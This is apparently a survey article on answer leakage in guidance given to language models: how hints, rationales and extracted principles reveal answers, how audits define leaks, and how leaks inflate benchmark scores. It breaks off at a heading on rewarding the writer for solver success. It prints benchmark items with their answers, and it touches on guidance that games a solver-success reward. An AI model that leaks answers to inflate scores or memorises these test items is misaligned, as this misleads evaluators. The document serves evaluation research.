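# Answer leakage in hints, rationales and extracted principles: how it happens, how it is checked, and what it does to measured results

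## What guidance is, who writes it and who uses it

*Guidance* is text meant to help a language model solve a problem. Answer leakage occurs when guidance gives away the problem's answer. The *writer* is the model or person that produces the guidance, and the *solver* is the model that attempts the problem after reading it. One model can fill both roles.

Most of the research concerns reasoning benchmarks, which are fixed sets of multi-step problems with known answers. *Accuracy* is the share of problems that the solver answers correctly. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, many studies also report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a solver has a 20% chance of getting a problem right on each attempt, its pass@4 on that problem is about 59%. The *guided gain* is the solver's score with guidance minus its score without.

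Exact matching can miss correct answers, since "no solution" and "none" mean the same thing. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, collected 23,777 puzzles from a public website and found that exact matching caught only 45–60% of the answers they finally counted as correct. For the rest, they used a second language model as a judge to check whether the solver's answer agreed with the reference answer. Researchers also use language models to judge guidance. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), the judge is given the true answer and one piece of guidance, and outputs yes or no for whether the guidance reveals the answer.

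### Hints, rationales and extracted principles

One problem can illustrate all three main kinds of guidance. The problem, from *CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024), is to find all positive integer solutions of x³ + 3 = 4y(y + 1).

A *hint* points towards a step in a particular problem. CHAMP gives the hint "Express x³ as the product of two factors involving y", which leaves the solver to find the factors and work out what follows from them.

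A *rationale* explains step by step why an answer is correct. Here it might read: "x³ equals (2y − 1)(2y + 3), these factors share no divisor, so each is a cube, and no two cubes differ by 4." Anyone who follows this knows that the equation has no solutions, even though the rationale does not include that conclusion.

An *extracted principle* is a lesson drawn from a finished solution or a past mistake, such as "if two positive whole numbers share no divisor and their product is a cube, each of them is a cube." In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), a model reads an analysis of an earlier error and condenses it into a general principle of under twenty words.

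These kinds of guidance overlap. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a model the correct answer and asks for an explanation, which is a rationale, then has the model turn that explanation into an abstract hint. In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the one observation that makes a problem solvable, which they call a mathematical primitive. It reads like a principle, but they extract it from a problem's own solution and give it to a solver working on the same problem. A lesson drawn from a different problem would have much less opportunity to leak the answer.

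### Training on problems the model never solves

One use of guidance is in reinforcement learning from correct answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, explain where this breaks down. In the widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and training weights it by how far it stands above or below its group:

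Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With success probability p and G attempts, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight attempts that comes to 99% on a problem the model solves half the time, and to about 8% on one it solves once in a hundred tries. The hardest problems, which have the most to teach, are mostly wasted.

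The share of training problems wasted because no attempt succeeds depends on the model. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, never produced a correct attempt on 40.2% of its training problems over the whole run. The researchers then had the model write its own hints from the reference solution, in up to three strengths, whenever every attempt in a group failed. The unsolved share fell to 30.0%, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with no hints at test time, rose from 21.9% to 23.9%. For the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the unsolved share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, but accuracy still rose by 1.3 points.

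Developers of large models use the technique too. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding partial sketches of the reasoning to hard problems and revealing less of each sketch as training goes on. In *Beacon* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images with tools, a stronger model writes an "answer-free hint" only after every attempt has failed.

In all these cases the solver must eventually solve problems without hints, so correct attempts made with a hint are not enough to show that the hint was useful. Xia and colleagues contrast "try factoring the left-hand side", a strategy the solver might have found unaided, with a hint that writes out the finished factorisation. They argue that attempts that succeed because the hint supplied the critical step are unlikely to help once the hint is gone.

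### Measuring what a model can do with help

The other use is evaluation. Mao and colleagues built CHAMP to test whether models can use help at all. They took 270 high-school competition problems from a classic training book, turned proofs into questions with a checkable answer where they could, and wrote the guidance by hand. They wrote 54 *concepts*, or general facts such as the formula for the difference of two squares, and 330 *hints*, or tricks for a particular problem, such as "Add 1 to both sides." GPT-4 graded the final answers, and in a manual check of 500 examples, more than 97% of its grades were correct.

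| Accuracy on CHAMP (%) | Problem only | With concepts | With hints | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.1 | 57.0 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 51.9 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.8 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 49.6 |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.2 |

Concepts alone barely change scores, probably because the models already know them. Hints raise the scores of the three stronger models in the table by 4 to 10 points, but barely help PaLM 2 Medium. The content of the guidance also matters. When Mao and colleagues replaced each useful concept with a random one from the same branch of mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped from 58.1% to 51.9%.

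Final-answer accuracy on CHAMP can overstate reasoning ability, since a guesser that always gives the most common answer of the right type (a number, an expression, yes or no, a list) would score 33.0%. Mao and colleagues therefore also read full solutions line by line, on a quarter of the problems for each of four models. When GPT-4 was given concepts and hints, its final answers got no better (54.4% before, 52.9% after), but the share of its solutions that were correct throughout nearly doubled, from 17.6% to 33.8%. This is some evidence that the hand-written hints didn't simply give away answers, which would probably have raised final-answer accuracy without improving the reasoning.

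The models in that study are long out of date, but the dataset is still in use, for instance in *Not All Gap Correction Helps* (2026). Hints also still help current models. A fifth of the puzzles Sharma and colleagues collected come with hints from the puzzle's author. When these hints were withheld, accuracy fell by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. These drops were measured on about 40 puzzles, so their exact size is uncertain, but accuracy on puzzles without hints changed by at most 1.4 points between the same two runs.

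Guidance can also make a benchmark more informative when it is so hard that every model scores near zero and better models can't be distinguished from worse ones. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) deliberately made such a set by selecting competition problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved less than 10% of the time. They then built hints from *privileged information*, which is information that the writer has but the solver will not have when tested. Here it was a human-written solution to each problem, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet split into three partial solutions, each containing the one before, under the instruction "Do not give away the boxed answer". Accuracy rose from almost 0% with no hints to 80% with all three. The gap between the two Gemini models was widest with one or two hints and nearly disappeared with none or three.

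It is hard to say how much of that 80% is reasoning. The instruction rules out revealing the boxed answer but not the line above it. The sample problem in the prompt is a trigonometric equation, and its solution lists the five possible values of 5x − 45° just before the answer. A final hint that stopped there would comply with the instruction and leave the solver only some addition and division.

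van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, turned the amount of help into a dial. In one of their methods the solver sees the first part of the reference solution, anything from none of it to the whole, after a rewording that takes out the answer itself. Small models that score near zero unaided then produce a measurable curve, and the curve helps to predict how larger models will do without hints. Across several model families the median forecasting error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

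Such forecasts depend on hints leaving the ranking of models roughly unchanged. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the ranking holds within families whose models differ mainly in size. Zhou and colleagues compared models from different developers and found that the ranking changed. GPT-4o matched or beat the Gemini models without hints but scored more than 30 points below Gemini 1.5 Flash with them. A guided score partly measures how well a model uses help, which is not quite the same ability as solving the problem alone.

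In answer leakage, the answer reaches the solver through the text given with the problem, so even a new benchmark can be affected. This differs from benchmark contamination, in which the test items were in the model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports contamination in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which wrote out 80% of the test problems in the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K together with their answers.

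### Why the writer sees the answer

Researchers seldom ask the writer to work from the problem alone, because guidance matters most on hard problems, which the writer may also be unable to solve. *Beacon* notes that even its expert model may fail to solve the problem.

Xing and colleagues measured how much seeing the solution helps a guidance writer. They asked models to name the key idea in 182 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, first from the problem alone and then with a full correct solution in view. The success rate rose from 82% to 100% for GPT-5.4 and from 25% to 92% for Qwen3.6-27B.

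Solvers benefit from better-informed guidance. GPT-5.4-mini solved 50.5% of these problems unaided and 63.7% with a primitive that GPT-5.4 wrote from the problem alone. It solved 72.0% when GPT-5.4 drafted the primitive from the answer and its rationale and human experts then reviewed the draft. All twelve models in the study gained between 17.6 and 29.7 points from the reviewed primitives.

The extra 8 points for GPT-5.4-mini may have more than one cause. A writer who has the solution picks the right idea more often, and the human review must have helped too. But guidance written with the answer in view may also steer the solver towards that answer in ways that guidance written without it could not. Xing and colleagues removed the answer wherever it appeared literally, which rules out only the most obvious kind of leak.

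The writer therefore has to make a correct answer more likely without disclosing it, even though disclosing it would be the most reliable way to do so. Xia and colleagues train a hint writer alongside the solver. They show the writer the reference solution and one of the solver's failed attempts, and they impose a fixed penalty on any hint that leaks the final answer or a key intermediate computation. A writer without the solution could still leak an answer it had worked out itself, but seeing the solution lets it leak the answer to every problem, including those far beyond its own ability.

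## What counts as revealing the answer

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* includes a problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, along with a few machine-written hints. A bag holds two red beads and two green ones. Three times, someone draws a bead at random and replaces it with a red one, whatever its colour. The task is to find the probability that the bag then holds only red beads. One hint is to use a tree diagram, and another is to use a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one.

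The bag ends up all red only if both green beads come out, so exactly two of the three draws must be green. That can happen in three orders:

- green, green, red: 2/4 × 1/4 × 4/4 = 4/32
- green, red, green: 2/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32
- red, green, green: 2/4 × 2/4 × 1/4 = 2/32

The answer is the sum, 9/32.

### Five hints for the bead problem

"Track the number of green beads" is *mere method*. It points the solver at the right quantity and leaves all the work to do.

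The hint "Add the three orders in which two greens can be drawn" supplies a *decisive intermediate step*, a piece of reasoning after which the rest is routine. The solver no longer has to notice that exactly two draws must be green or that this can happen in three ways, and only has to do some multiplication and an addition.

"The answer has denominator 32" is *narrowing*. It rules out candidate answers, so guessing becomes easier, but it explains nothing about the beads.

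A statement is an *answer-equivalent leak* if it lets the solver get the answer without the intended reasoning. One example is "The three chances are 4/32, 3/32 and 2/32". Another is "the chance that a green bead is left is 23/32", because the solver only has to subtract that number from 1.

"The answer is 9/32" is a *direct leak*.

These five can't be ranked on a single scale. The hint about three orders supplies far more of the reasoning than the hint about the denominator, yet it contains no part of the answer. A solver that can't work out the chance of a single order gains little from it but can use the denominator to make a better guess.

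A writer can also disguise a direct leak. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) describes an experiment in which solvers receive the answer to a mathematics problem as a plain number or as an expression with two or four operators. For the beads, the two-operator version could be "4/32 + 3/32 + 2/32". A text search for "9/32" would miss it, but a model that can add could easily work out the answer.

Some answers have many parts and can leak one part at a time. In ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the answer is a grid of filled cells. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies what happens when one model continues from another's reasoning, therefore uses two reviewer models on these puzzles. One looks for where the complete answer appears, and the other records which cells each stretch of text reveals.

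### Narrowing, in guesses and in bits

Narrowing is easiest to measure in multiple-choice questions. If n options are equally likely, a blind guess has a 1/n chance of being right, and the solver lacks log₂ n bits of information. With four options, the chance is 25% and the solver lacks two bits. A hint that rules out two wrong options raises the chance to 50% and supplies one of those bits. An experimenter would record a guided gain of 25 points even though the solver was still guessing.

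The bead problem has no answer options, but its plausible answers are still limited. Three draws from four beads have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely outcomes, so the answer must be a multiple of 1/64. Excluding 0 and 1 leaves 63 candidates, of which only 16 have denominator 32 in lowest terms. The hint therefore raises the chance that a blind guess is correct from 1.6% to 6.3%, a gain of about two bits of information. Repeated attempts magnify the effect, so the hint can inflate pass@k scores more than single-attempt accuracy. Over 16 independent guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 23% to 64%.

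Because real solvers don't guess blindly, the value of ruling out options depends on what they already believe. If a solver is torn between options B and C, and B is right, ruling out A and D adds nothing, but ruling out C reveals the answer.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to write hints for larger models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The method comes close to narrowing by design, because every hint must ask the solver to distinguish between two plausible alternatives without revealing which is right. If both alternatives were among four options and one was correct, such a hint would double the expected score of someone guessing at random, without breaking the rule. This doesn't appear to have happened, since models that saw the hint and the options but not the image recovered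 the answer no better than from the options alone.

Research on hints for factual questions treats narrowing as a merit. *TriviaHG* (2024) introduced a score called *convergence*, and *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) gives it as

S = 1 − (|V| − 1) / |C|

Here C is a list of up to 20 plausible answers generated by a language model, and V is the set of candidates that the hint fits. The score is 0 if the hint doesn't fit the correct answer, and 1 if it fits only that answer. With the 63 fractions as C, "track the number of green beads" scores almost 0, the denominator hint scores 0.76, and the direct leak scores 1.

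Hints that single out the answer therefore get the top score on this measure, even if they simply state it. This may be why *HintEval* (2025), a software toolkit for judging hints, scores convergence and answer leakage separately. A good hint in this tradition points to one answer without naming it. For example, if the answer is Tuesday, the hint "it is named after the Norse god Týr" points only to that day, but the solver still has to know some mythology.

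### What different audits count as a leak

Researchers who check guidance for leaks define a leak in very different ways. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) uses the narrowest definition, under which a hint leaks if it contains the final answer word for word. Of the five bead hints, only "the answer is 9/32" leaks by this definition.

The reviewer model in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* also flags any value or expression mathematically equal to the answer. Its instructions exempt methods, reformulations and "partial setups", and tell it not to solve the problem. It should flag "4/32 + 3/32 + 2/32" but pass "4/32, 3/32 and 2/32", although the two are equally useful to a solver. The reviewer is never shown the problem, so nothing in its input indicates that the three chances only need to be added.

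Another problem from the same work asks for the generating function (a polynomial whose coefficients count possibilities) for sharing balls among five jugglers, at most seven each, and then for the number of ways to share 25 balls. One machine-written hint gives the polynomial for a single juggler and adds that the full function is its fifth power, which answers the first half of the question. The hint still counts as clean under this definition because the reference answer is only the final count, 926.

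In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) had small models write hints for themselves after seeing the right answer. They rejected hints that contained the answer and, after three failed tries, masked the answer. Masking "9/32" would remove the direct leak but not the three chances. They acknowledge that subtle leaks may remain and that their filter may reject harmless hints.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* They study self-distillation, a form of training in which a frozen copy of a model receives privileged information and supplies word-by-word targets for the model's own attempts. They compare copies given a full solution, a named strategy, a more abstract hint or just the final answer. Strategies that contained answers would undermine the comparison, so a language model with access to each problem and its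 solution audits them. It labels guidance "direct" if it states the answer, and "equivalent" if it states a conclusion that settles the answer "without carrying out the intended solution". A useful strategy doesn't count as a leak, however much easier it makes the problem.

Under this definition, the 23/32 hint is clearly a leak. The hint that gives the three chances is also a leak if adding three fractions isn't part of what the problem was meant to exercise. The denominator hint is not a leak, because it leaves 16 possible answers.

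Tutoring researchers define revealing the answer more broadly, because a tutor who does the thinking for a student has failed even if the student writes the last line of the solution. *SafeTutors* (2026) counts a tutor as revealing the answer if it gives either the final answer or a key intermediate step from the reference solution. The tutor may describe the type of step to take.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It tests whether AI tutors treat students differently according to background, and leakage is one of the behaviours it scores. Human annotators mark a leak when the tutor states any part of the final answer, a near-equivalent form of it, or a key intermediate result that the student should have derived. For 2 × 12, even "20 + 4" is a leak. Repeating what the student has already worked out, asking a question, or hinting at the direction to take does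 not count as a leak. By this rubric, giving "32" leaks part of the answer, and giving the three orders leaks a step in the reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues gave their reviewer model even broader instructions. They told it to report a leak when in doubt, and to flag the name of a key concept and any hint so specific "that only one next thought is possible". A question is acceptable only if it has no subject content. Read literally, these instructions require the model to flag even "track the number of green beads".

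| Would the definition flag this hint? | *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | Tian and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, human rubric | Zhao and colleagues, model instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Track the number of green beads" | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Add the three orders…" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The answer has denominator 32" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The three chances are…" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
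| "The answer is 9/32" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A writer that produced only the first four hints, in equal numbers, would have a leak rate of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%, depending on which column's definition is used. Leak rates from different audits are therefore comparable only if the definitions match. Under a narrow definition, hints with a leak rate near zero can still help a good deal with the answer.

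Reviewers don't always apply the written rule literally. In a chemistry dialogue from Zhao and colleagues, the student must name the state in which water is neither quite liquid nor quite gas. The tutor asks what happens to the boundary between liquid and gas as temperature and pressure rise. Both the model and the human annotators marked this question as no leak, even though it contains a lot of subject content.

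Other instructions barely define a boundary. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) uses a reviewer model to decide whether a set of hints reveals "too much information about the answer", and leaves the model to judge how much is too much.

### Principles that keep the details of one problem

An extracted principle is supposed to help with other problems. If it keeps the details of the problem it came from, it won't, whether or not it reveals the answer. This fault is separate from leakage, though the two are easy to confuse.

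Whether a hint leaks the answer is separate from whether it generalises. "With two red and two green beads, each draw has four equally likely results" doesn't leak the answer, but it barely helps with the original problem and is useless for a bag of ten. For a bag of n beads, two of them green, the chance that the bag is all red after three draws is 6(n − 1)/n³. This formula generalises to every such bag, but it is still an answer-equivalent leak for the bead problem, because setting n = 4 gives 18/64, or 9/32.

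Tian and colleagues try to prevent both faults when they extract guidance from solutions. One of their training problems is to order 2³⁰⁰⁹, 3²⁰⁰⁶ and 5¹⁰⁰³ by size. The solution rewrites the first two numbers as 8¹⁰⁰³ and 9¹⁰⁰³, so only 5, 8 and 9 need comparing. From this solution, their writer model extracted a named strategy of giving all the terms a common exponent, equal to the greatest common divisor of the original exponents. The strategy does not include the number 1003 because the instructions forbid using the problem's numbers or intermediate expressions.

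Their more abstract hint is to put the terms into a common form "so that comparison depends on a single varying attribute". The writer of a hint at this level has to check that it would apply, unchanged, to another problem of the same category that needs a different method. The check targets over-specific wording, but it should also remove many leaks, since a hint containing one problem's answer will rarely suit another. It also pushes the writer towards vagueness. A solver that doesn't already know the trick with exponents may get nothing from advice about a single varying attribute.

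### Whether there is a natural boundary

Any useful hint makes the correct answer more likely, which is one reason to doubt that there is a natural boundary between helping a solver and revealing the answer. Suppose a solver is guessing among four options. A hint that teaches it enough of a method to reach 50% accuracy provides one bit of information, the same as a hint that rules out two wrong options. Neither scores nor measures based only on the probability of the correct answer can distinguish the two hints.

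Leaks can't be defined by logic alone either. The wording of the bead problem already determines its answer, 9/32, so if a leak were anything that settles the answer when combined with the problem, every hint would be a leak. A workable definition has to consider how much work the hint leaves, which depends on the solver. The hint about Týr gives Tuesday away to some readers but means nothing to others. The hint about three orders leaves a strong model almost nothing to do, but a weak model may still get the multiplication wrong.

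The best argument on the other side is that hints differ in kind, because some carry information about the answer itself and others help only someone who goes on to do the work. Someone who has never seen the bead problem learns nothing about its answer from "track the number of green beads", however much that hint would help a solver. The same person learns part of the answer from "the answer has denominator 32" and all of it from "the answer is 9/32".

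Some hints reveal the answer and others don't, but the difference isn't whether they state an answer or a method. CHAMP's equation x³ + 3 = 4y(y + 1) has no positive integer solutions. The hint "Look for a contradiction" only names a method, but it also tells the solver that there are none. An auditor who exempts every useful strategy would allow it. Testing hints on someone who hasn't seen the problem can also miss decisive steps. The hint about three orders reveals almost nothing to someone who hasn't seen the bead problem, even though it supplies most of the reasoning needed to solve it.

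Whether supplying a decisive step should count as revealing the answer depends on what the guidance is for. If the aim is to tell whether a higher score reflects reasoning or a disclosed answer, information about the answer matters most. If a student or a model in training is supposed to learn to find the step, supplying it defeats the purpose, which is why Xia and colleagues penalise such hints.

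Even then, someone has to choose which steps are key. A solver who treats the beads as a Markov chain tracks the chance of having two, one or no green beads after each draw and never lists the three orders. For that solver, the hint about orders describes a different method, and the intermediate values to protect are the chances after the second draw: 1/4 for two greens, 5/8 for one and 1/8 for none. *SafeTutors* compares the tutor's words with one reference solution, so a tutor who gives away the key step of another valid solution may pass.

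## How answers get into guidance that was meant to leave them out

Answers get into guidance in at least four ways. A writer that has seen the answer may reveal it despite instructions not to. A principle extracted from a solution may keep part of that solution. Task descriptions and error messages may contain the answer because their authors also decided what counts as correct. Rewarding a writer whenever the solver succeeds may also favour guidance that reveals the answer.

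### Telling the writer to leave the answer out

The simplest safeguard is to tell the writer to leave the answer out. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) study questions that lack facts the solver needs, such as a word problem cut down to its last sentence. A writer sees each question with its reference answer and has to turn the question into a complete request. Its instructions include "Do not include or hint at the reference answer in the prompt". They also forbid requirements that would "narrow the solution space" beyond what the question implies, and examples that make one answer more obvious than others.

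In a second experiment, the writer plays a teacher who answers the solver's questions about the missing facts. Richter and colleagues warn the writer that "the student will try to trick you" and tell it not to reveal the conclusion of a mathematics question, the correct option in a multiple-choice question, or the complete program for a coding task. They also tell it to reply "as if you do not have access to the reference answer".

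Multiple-choice questions need more detailed rules because guidance can reveal the answer through an option's letter, as in "Choose C", or through its content. Verdict words such as "correct" and "wrong" can also narrow the choice. Careful instructions therefore ban option letters, the wording of the options and verdicts on any of them. Richter and colleagues also reject prompts that announce an answer with a phrase such as "The best option is".

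A writer can follow all these rules and still leak the answer. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the options are Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Neptune. The hint "think about the largest planet" contains no letter, option or verdict, but anyone who knows that Jupiter is the largest planet can answer without knowing how fast any of the planets rotates.

Strict instructions also make the writer less useful. Richter and colleagues tell it to treat the question as its "only input", which largely defeats the purpose of showing it the answer. In their tests, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.4% on complete arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 1.1% when everything but the final question was removed, and 8.9% after the writer rewrote those shortened questions. On a set of medical questions, rewriting lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 74.9%.

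Yet the instructions didn't stop every leak. The researchers' automatic checks for copied or announced answers rejected 18.0% of the writer's medical prompts.

### Extracting principles from attempts

A principle extracted from a particular solution or mistake can retain some of its details. LEAP (Learning Principles), a method published in 2024, handles those details in two stages. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which a model makes 20 attempts at a few worked examples with known answers. From each failed attempt, the model writes a "low-level" principle specific to that example. It then generalises these into "high-level" principles, which go into the prompt for new questions.

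For the bead problem, a low-level principle might be "Don't stop at the first order. Add 4/32, 3/32 and 2/32." This describes the mistake fairly, but it is also an answer-equivalent leak. A high-level version might be "Add up every order in which the required draws can happen." Only the second stage, which produces the high-level version, removes the leak, so a solver shown the low-level principle still gets the equivalent of the answer.

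*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* describes a method that asks for a general principle from the start. A stronger model receives the question, a failed attempt and the reference reasoning, then lists the errors and writes a corrected solution, whose final answer must match the reference. A separate prompt then presents this analysis and asks for a "concise, generalizable principle" of under 20 words.

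The word limit encourages generality but doesn't prevent leaks, since "The answer is 9/32" is only four words. The prompt also doesn't forbid stating the answer. The main safeguard is that the method applies its principles to questions other than those they came from. For GSM8K, it draws them from 800 training questions and tests on 500 others.

A leaked answer such as 9/32 is almost always useless on a different question, but on the original question every detail that survives extraction can help, including the denominator, the number of cases or the form of the result. A higher score on the original question then can't show whether the solver learned a lesson or received part of the answer. Xing and colleagues took this risk when they gave solvers a primitive from the same problem's solution. Methods such as RLAD also carry it, because one model writes an abstraction of a problem and another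 uses it on that problem.

In an example from Richter and colleagues, an instruction containing leaked answers barely helped on new problems. They used an existing optimiser, GEPA, to improve a general instruction for coding tasks with incomplete descriptions. GEPA revises an instruction in response to failures on training problems, and the revised version included the expected results of particular problems, for instance that `degree_radian(120)` should return 6875.493541569878. On separate test problems, the solver scored 34.1% with the revised instruction and 33.9% without it. A test on the training problems could have made the instruction look like a large improvement.

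LEAP's principles didn't help on new questions either. Lee and colleagues compared LEAP with ordinary prompting that used the same kind of worked examples. GPT-4o averaged 68.4% across seven benchmarks with either method. GPT-4o-mini averaged 60.7% with the principles and 61.1% without, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 42.9% with them and 43.4% without. If principles like these produced a large gain on the questions they came from, leakage would be a likely explanation.

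Keeping the source questions separate from the test questions is a weaker safeguard when the solver receives more than the principle. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, each stored error includes the principle, the original question, a shortened version of the mistake, and the corrected solution with its answer. For each new question, the system retrieves the most similar entries and shows them to the solver. If a test question were in the store by accident, it would be its own closest match, and the solver would see its answer. A near-duplicate with the same numbers could be almost as harmful.

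The principles account for little of that method's gain. In one test on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, the system used an answer key to identify which first attempts were wrong. GPT-3.5 scored 68.6% with the full store and 67.8% without the principles. The source of the stored solutions also matters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.0% on GSM-Hard with a store built from that benchmark, but 35.0% with one built from MATH. With no store, it scored 34.2% when the answer key was used to pick the best of three attempts.

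So most of the benefit for Llama came from seeing solutions to problems from the same benchmark. Such problems may share a method, which is a legitimate reason for the gain, or they may share wording and numbers. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Task descriptions and error messages

Answers can also leak through text that people don't usually think of as a hint, such as error messages. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) tested which error messages best help AI agents (language models that use software to carry out tasks). In the main experiment, an agent submits a recipe to a program that checks it against a set of rules. One rule is that coconut milk doesn't belong in French cuisine, and another requires a particular brand of certified gluten-free flour. If the program rejects the recipe, the agent can revise and resubmit it up to five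 times.

The experiment compared three kinds of error message:

- a generic notice that the recipe had failed
- a plain-English explanation of what was wrong
- the same explanation with a machine-readable suggestion that contained the fix, such as the name of the flour or an exact amount.

Only the suggestions were supposed to contain the fix, but in an early version of the experiment the agents did about as well with plain English. Canedo and Chethan traced this to two leaks.

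The first leak was in the plain-English messages, which named the required brands, amounts and replacement ingredients, so the comparison condition contained the answers it was supposed to lack. Canedo and Chethan rewrote the messages to describe only the problem, for example that the recipe needed "a specific certified gluten-free flour brand".

The gap between the two conditions still didn't widen as expected, which led to the discovery of the second leak. The experiment's software copied each task's description and success criteria, which were notes for the experimenter, into the agent's prompt. One of these notes was that the agent should "replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". The answer therefore reached the agent in all three conditions, which raised the two lower scores and made the suggestions look less useful.

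Both leaks happened because the people who wrote the checking program knew which fixes it would accept and described success in those terms. A description that is clear to an experimenter is likely to reveal the answer to an agent.

| Success after both fixes (%) | Generic notice | Plain English | Plain English and suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
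| GPT-4o mini | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Each figure comes from ten tasks with three attempts per task. The suggestions gave the two Claude models a clear advantage, but the difference for GPT-4o mini could easily be chance. The clearest case was a task that broke three rules at once. Across the three models, agents never completed it with the generic notice or with plain English, but succeeded in seven of nine attempts with the suggestions. In a second experiment, with a billing program, the success rate was 47.8% with plain English and 100% with suggestions. Canedo and Chethan advise caution about the 100% score because the same people designed the method and wrote the billing rules.

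Canedo and Chethan take these results as evidence that structured messages work better than prose, but the structured messages now contain the fix and the prose messages don't. In the early version, both contained the fix and they roughly tied, though that comparison was flawed because the task prompts leaked the answer too. Even so, the results fit a simpler explanation, that agents do better when they are told the answer. A fourth condition, with the fix in plain English, would help settle the question.

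The plain-English messages still contained information about the answer, even without the literal fixes. In a meringue task, the explanation of what was wrong was already a complete instruction, so the suggestion added nothing. In a recipe-scaling task, agents succeeded in eight of nine attempts with plain English and six of nine with the suggestion, because the explanation let them calculate the amounts themselves. Canedo and Chethan acknowledge that the explanations narrow the possible fixes, and that vaguer or more detailed wording would have changed the results.

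To catch such leaks in future, Canedo and Chethan provide a program that searches all the task text an agent will see. It looks for the accepted fixes, which it takes from the checker's own data, and for hand-picked clues such as the scaling ratio "1.625" and the phrase "11 eggs". This takes little effort and finds leaks that someone has anticipated, but it will miss a paraphrase that nobody put on the list.

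In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) found similar leaks in a benchmark that tests whether agents can find facts in datasheets, which are manufacturers' technical documents for electronic components. The main set has 25 facts, such as a sensor's supply voltage, about three components. For each fact, the researchers recorded the correct value, its page, the exact source text, the strings a correct answer must contain, and the scoring tolerance.

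The software that built the agent's prompt copied in the whole record, including the answer and details of how leniently the benchmark would mark it. The people who chose the facts had also written a short description of each one, and most of these descriptions revealed the number.

Ye and Lin closed the first leak with a list of the fields that may appear in the prompt. This is safer than a list of forbidden strings, because a new field stays out until someone decides to include it. The list doesn't help if a permitted field contains the answer, so they also had to rewrite the descriptions. They changed another item because its operating condition happened to equal its answer. They then added 12 automatic tests to stop the leaks from returning and ran all the experiments again.

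After the fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each found all 25 facts in all three runs. Qwen3.6-27B found 23, 19 and 15, and missed the rest largely because of a fault in the software that served the model. The leak made the test invalid, but it could not have raised the first two models' scores above the ones they got without it, since 25 is the maximum.

The leak might help explain an earlier result in the project, in which a Qwen model gave the correct value for every fact without opening any datasheets. Ye and Lin found that a formatting constraint had prevented it from using its tools, but this doesn't explain how it got the values right. If the run took place before the fix, the prompt could have supplied them. However, the model made up its source quotations even though the leaking prompt contained the real ones, which counts against this explanation.

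The models seem unlikely to have recalled so many correct values from memory. After the fix, Ye and Lin gave Claude and GPT-5.1 either empty documents or the wrong datasheet. The models offered an answer in eight of 100 runs, and all eight were wrong.

Rerunning the experiments doesn't undo decisions that researchers made while a leak was open. Ye and Lin settled the questions, the required strings and the confidence thresholds between 5 and 12 May 2026, and closed the leak on 18 May. If they had relaxed a requirement because leaking runs seemed to justify it, the relaxed version would still be in use.

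To check for this, a second annotator worked out the required strings again from the datasheets without seeing the originals. The annotator answered 23 of the 25 items, and the numbers matched on 21 of those after the researchers allowed for differences in notation. But the instructions for this check leaked part of the correct answer to one item by using "1.7" as a formatting example, and an earlier draft had given away four answers.

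### Rewarding the writer for the solver's success

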